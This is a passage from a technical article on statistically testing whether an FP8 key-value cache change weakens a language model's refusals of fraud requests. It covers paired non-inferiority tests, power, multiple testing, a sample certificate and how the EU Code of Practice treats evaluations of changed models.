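The exact two-sided McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.29, so the evaluation detected no difference. The observed discordance rate for fraud is 1.1 percent, and its Wilson interval extends to 1.7 percent, within the planned 2 percent. At the observed rate, the MDE is 0.66 points. Outcomes on the harmless requests changed more often than the operator expected. Their discordance rate is 5.2 percent, with an interval extending to 6.8 percent, so under Zhuang and colleagues' rule the operator has to raise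 the published MDE from 2.0 points to 2.3.

For the baseline repeat, the operator runs the fraud requests again with the old cache and a different batch size, and finds five losses and six gains. The new cache had 14 losses, so people read all 14 pairs of replies before the release. The positive control is a 4-bit cache that human readers had already judged slightly less safe. It produces 70 losses and 20 gains, with a 90 percent interval for the net loss of 1.7 to 3.3 points. The evaluation can therefore detect a loss not much larger than the margin.

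An evaluation with only 200 fraud requests, two losses and one gain would have given a McNemar's p-value of 1.0, the most reassuring value possible, even though the data would have been compatible with a loss of 2.5 points, or about 5,000 extra harmful answers. Even if no scores had changed, the exact upper limit for 200 requests would have been 1.5 points, so an evaluation this small could have passed only if the new cache had gained more refusals than it lost.

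### Requiring every test to pass

The operator certifies the cache only if both tests pass, so it can run each at the 5 percent level without correcting for multiple tests, for the reason given earlier. This would still be true with ten tests. Requiring both tests to pass does lower the power, however. Two independent tests with 80 percent power each will both pass a harmless change only 64 percent of the time. To get 80 percent for the pair, each test needs about 89 percent, which takes roughly 1,680 fraud requests and 590 harmless ones. The larger samples in the plan give about 87 percent for the pair, after the scorer corrections.

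If ten categories of harm each have their own non-inferiority test with 80 percent power, a change with no effect will pass all ten only 11 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent takes a little over twice as many prompts in every category. An operator that can't run that many should cover fewer categories in the certificate and say which ones it left out.

An operator that tries several cache formats and adopts any that passes needs to correct for the number of tests. Suppose it tests five formats at the 5 percent level, each format's true loss equals the margin, and the results are independent. At least one format will then pass 23 percent of the time. Testing each format at the 1 percent level brings that risk back to 5 percent. At that level, the upper limit for the FP8 cache would be 0.93 points, above the corrected margin of 0.90. The 14 losses and 8 gains that support a certificate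 when FP8 is the only candidate would therefore not support one if it was one of five.

The operator may also want to keep the fraud result if the over-refusal test fails. It can do this without a correction if the plan puts the fraud test first and lets the over-refusal test count only if the fraud test passes. The operator can't choose the order after seeing which test failed.

### After a failed or inconclusive result

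If the whole interval lies beyond the margin, as it did for the positive control, the operator has shown that the change is too harmful and should keep the old state. The operator may then try a repair, such as keeping the first two layers of the cache in 16 bits, which Xu and colleagues found worked for Qwen-2.5-7B. The repaired cache is a new serving state, so it needs its own plan and fresh prompts. If the operator chose the repair because it restored refusals on the old prompts, testing it on those prompts again would make it look better than it is.

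If the interval includes the margin, the result is inconclusive and the operator doesn't have a certificate. The operator can't widen the margin to fit the result. It also can't repeat the test until a run passes, because three independent attempts at the 5 percent level raise the risk of a false certificate to as much as 14 percent.

An operator who expects to need a second attempt can plan two tests, for example one after 1,000 requests and another after 2,000. Running each test at the 2.5 percent level keeps the total risk at 5 percent or below. Tango's upper limit for the fraud requests would then be 0.82 points instead of 0.72, and the change would still pass.

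The operator should also publish inconclusive results. The 200-request evaluation supports the statement "these data rule out a loss above 2.5 points, which is not enough for our 1-point margin". If the operator doesn't publish such results, outsiders can't tell whether a certificate came from the first attempt or the sixth.

### The published statement

The operator could publish the following text.

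| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | On English requests for help with fraud, the FP8 cache lowers the safe-response rate by less than 1 percentage point. On harmless requests, it changes the refusal rate by less than 3 points in either direction. The risk of a false certificate is at most about 5 percent. |
| Configuration | One set of BF16 weights, identified by checksum. Old state: BF16 cache. New state: FP8 cache in E4M3 with a largest value of 448 and fixed scales, converted to BF16 for attention. Both states: vLLM 0.19.1, Nvidia H100 chips, up to 64 requests per batch, prefix caching off, greedy decoding, the production system prompt. |
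| Margins | We declared 1 point and 3 points before the run. One point means 2,000 extra harmful answers per 200,000 fraud requests. Corrected for scoring errors, the margins are 0.90 and 2.8 points. |
| Fraud requests | n = 2,000, b = 14, c = 8. Net loss 0.30 points, upper 95 percent limit 0.72 (Tango). McNemar p = 0.29. |
| Harmless requests | n = 1,000, 30 newly refused, 22 newly answered. Net rise 0.8 points, 90 percent interval from a 0.4-point fall to a 2.0-point rise (Tango). |
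| Sensitivity | For fraud, 80 percent power to detect a difference of 0.89 points at the planned discordance rate, or 0.66 at the observed rate. For harmless requests, 2.3 points. |
| Controls | Baseline repeat: 5 losses, 6 gains. Positive control: 70 losses, 20 gains, which exceeds the margin as required. Scorer: caught 96 of 100 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 5 of 2,400 safe ones. |
| Scope | Single requests of up to 8,000 tokens. We did not test other kinds of harm, other languages, longer texts or conversations with several turns. |
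| Expiry | This statement lapses if we change the weights or anything in the configuration line, after 200,000 fraud requests, or after six months, whichever comes first. |
| Data | We publish an identifier and both scores for every prompt. Independent reviewers can read the replies. |

The same results could be reported misleadingly in a shorter announcement: "FP8 caching is safe. We found no statistically significant change in refusals (p = 0.29), and the refusal rate held steady at 96 percent." Both figures are accurate, since 95.7 rounds to 96. However, the operator with 200 requests could have written the same thing with a more reassuring p-value, and the first sentence covers every model, kind of request and way of using an FP8 cache. The announcement also omits the 14 requests that the model now answers.

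Singh makes a similar comparison with real data, reporting one evaluation of two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B in two ways. The short report gives accuracies of 74.28 and 73.70 percent. The longer report, from the same run, adds that 17.66 percent of the scores differed and that the evaluation used 1,000 questions, although a 2-point margin required 2,730 (about 3,780 with the correct multiplier for TOST).

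### Scope and expiry in a real certificate

The whitepaper from Kadadekar's Banterhearts project is a well-worded published certificate for an FP8 cache. It lists "FP8 is safe" as a forbidden claim. It covers only models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, short contexts and one version of vLLM, and it lists the changes that invalidate it, including a different cache format or a new set of judges. An operator outside those limits has to run the tests again.

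However, the whitepaper's worked example breaks the whitepaper's own limits by certifying a combination of settings that was never tested. The example is a Qwen2.5 1.5B model with a batch size of 8, prefix caching on and a temperature of 0.7, and the whitepaper concludes that the team has a "measured, not assumed" certificate for that exact configuration. But Kadadekar tested each of the three settings separately, changing one at a time from a baseline with a batch size of 1, no prefix caching and greedy decoding. The experiment covered 12 of 72 possible combinations, and the whitepaper itself says that joint effects are unmeasured.

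The whitepaper's exception for Qwen models also seems to understate the effect. It says FP8 increases their refusals of harmless requests by less than 1 percentage point. Of the 87 new refusals in the experiment, 79 came from the two Qwen models, which also had 20 changes in the other direction. If the five models supplied equal shares of the 11,778 pairs, the net rise for Qwen was about 1.3 points. That would still be within a 3-point margin, but the certificate should give the correct figure.

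Software updates are the hardest expiry condition to set. The whitepaper extends its certificate to neighbouring versions of vLLM that pass its reproducibility index, but that index compares how fast two versions run. Versions that run at the same speed can still do different arithmetic, so the index is poor evidence about refusals. But a certificate that lapses with every small patch may be impractical to maintain.

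An operator who uses greedy decoding and code that gives repeatable results can save work by running the certified prompts on the new state before and after the update. If every reply matches token for token, b and c are unchanged, and the certificate can carry over for the range of prompts and traffic it covers. If any replies differ, the operator has to score them again and recalculate the interval.

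### When a changed model may rely on earlier evaluations

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the EU Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code sets out the rules for testing such models. The Commission says the chapter concerns only a small number of providers, and the experts who led the drafting assumed 5 to 15. It therefore doesn't cover most operators who quantize an open model.

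The chapter does allow providers to reuse evaluations. A provider must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, but needn't repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". Its report to the EU's AI Office must explain why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If a deliberate change to the model materially undermines the explanation, the provider must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

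A new cache format triggers this duty if it materially changes the model's behaviour. The chapter's examples of material changes include further training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use, but not quantization, and the chapter gives no numerical threshold. A provider could settle the matter in advance by listing "any change of number format that lacks a current certificate" among the conditions in its report.

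The European Commission is more specific about a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Such a model is exempt from some requirements, including independent external evaluation. It has to meet three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question.
- Its scores on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities are no higher than the earlier model's, within "a negligible margin of error". The provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
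- There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think it has risen.

The provider must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information.

These conditions suit a smaller or weaker model better than a quantized one. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer who trains three sizes of a model together. According to the talk, if the developer shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safety measures to the others, there is little more to do for those. That makes sense for dangerous capabilities, which are usually weaker in smaller models.

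Quantization can remove refusals while reducing capabilities only slightly or not at all. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, Yi-1.5-9B's refusal rate fell by a net 3.5 points with a 4-bit cache, while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. A model like that could easily pass the benchmark condition. The third condition covers lost refusals, but mainly those the provider knows about, and a provider who never ran a paired test may not know about them. Published losses in similar models should count as reasonable grounds for suspicion, which a paired non-inferiority test on refusals would directly address. The chapter mentions adequate sample sizes and statistical power as signs of a sound evaluation, but doesn't require a test of equivalence.

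Developers' own frameworks cover evidence in less detail. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) notes that one safety analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that each release doesn't need a new one. The note gives no method for showing that a changed model still belongs to the category.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. It also reports that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. A non-inferiority test similarly assumes that a change makes safety unacceptably worse until the data rule this out. If OpenAI applied the same rule to serving changes, the invented evaluation with 200 requests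 and a p-value of 1.0 would fail.
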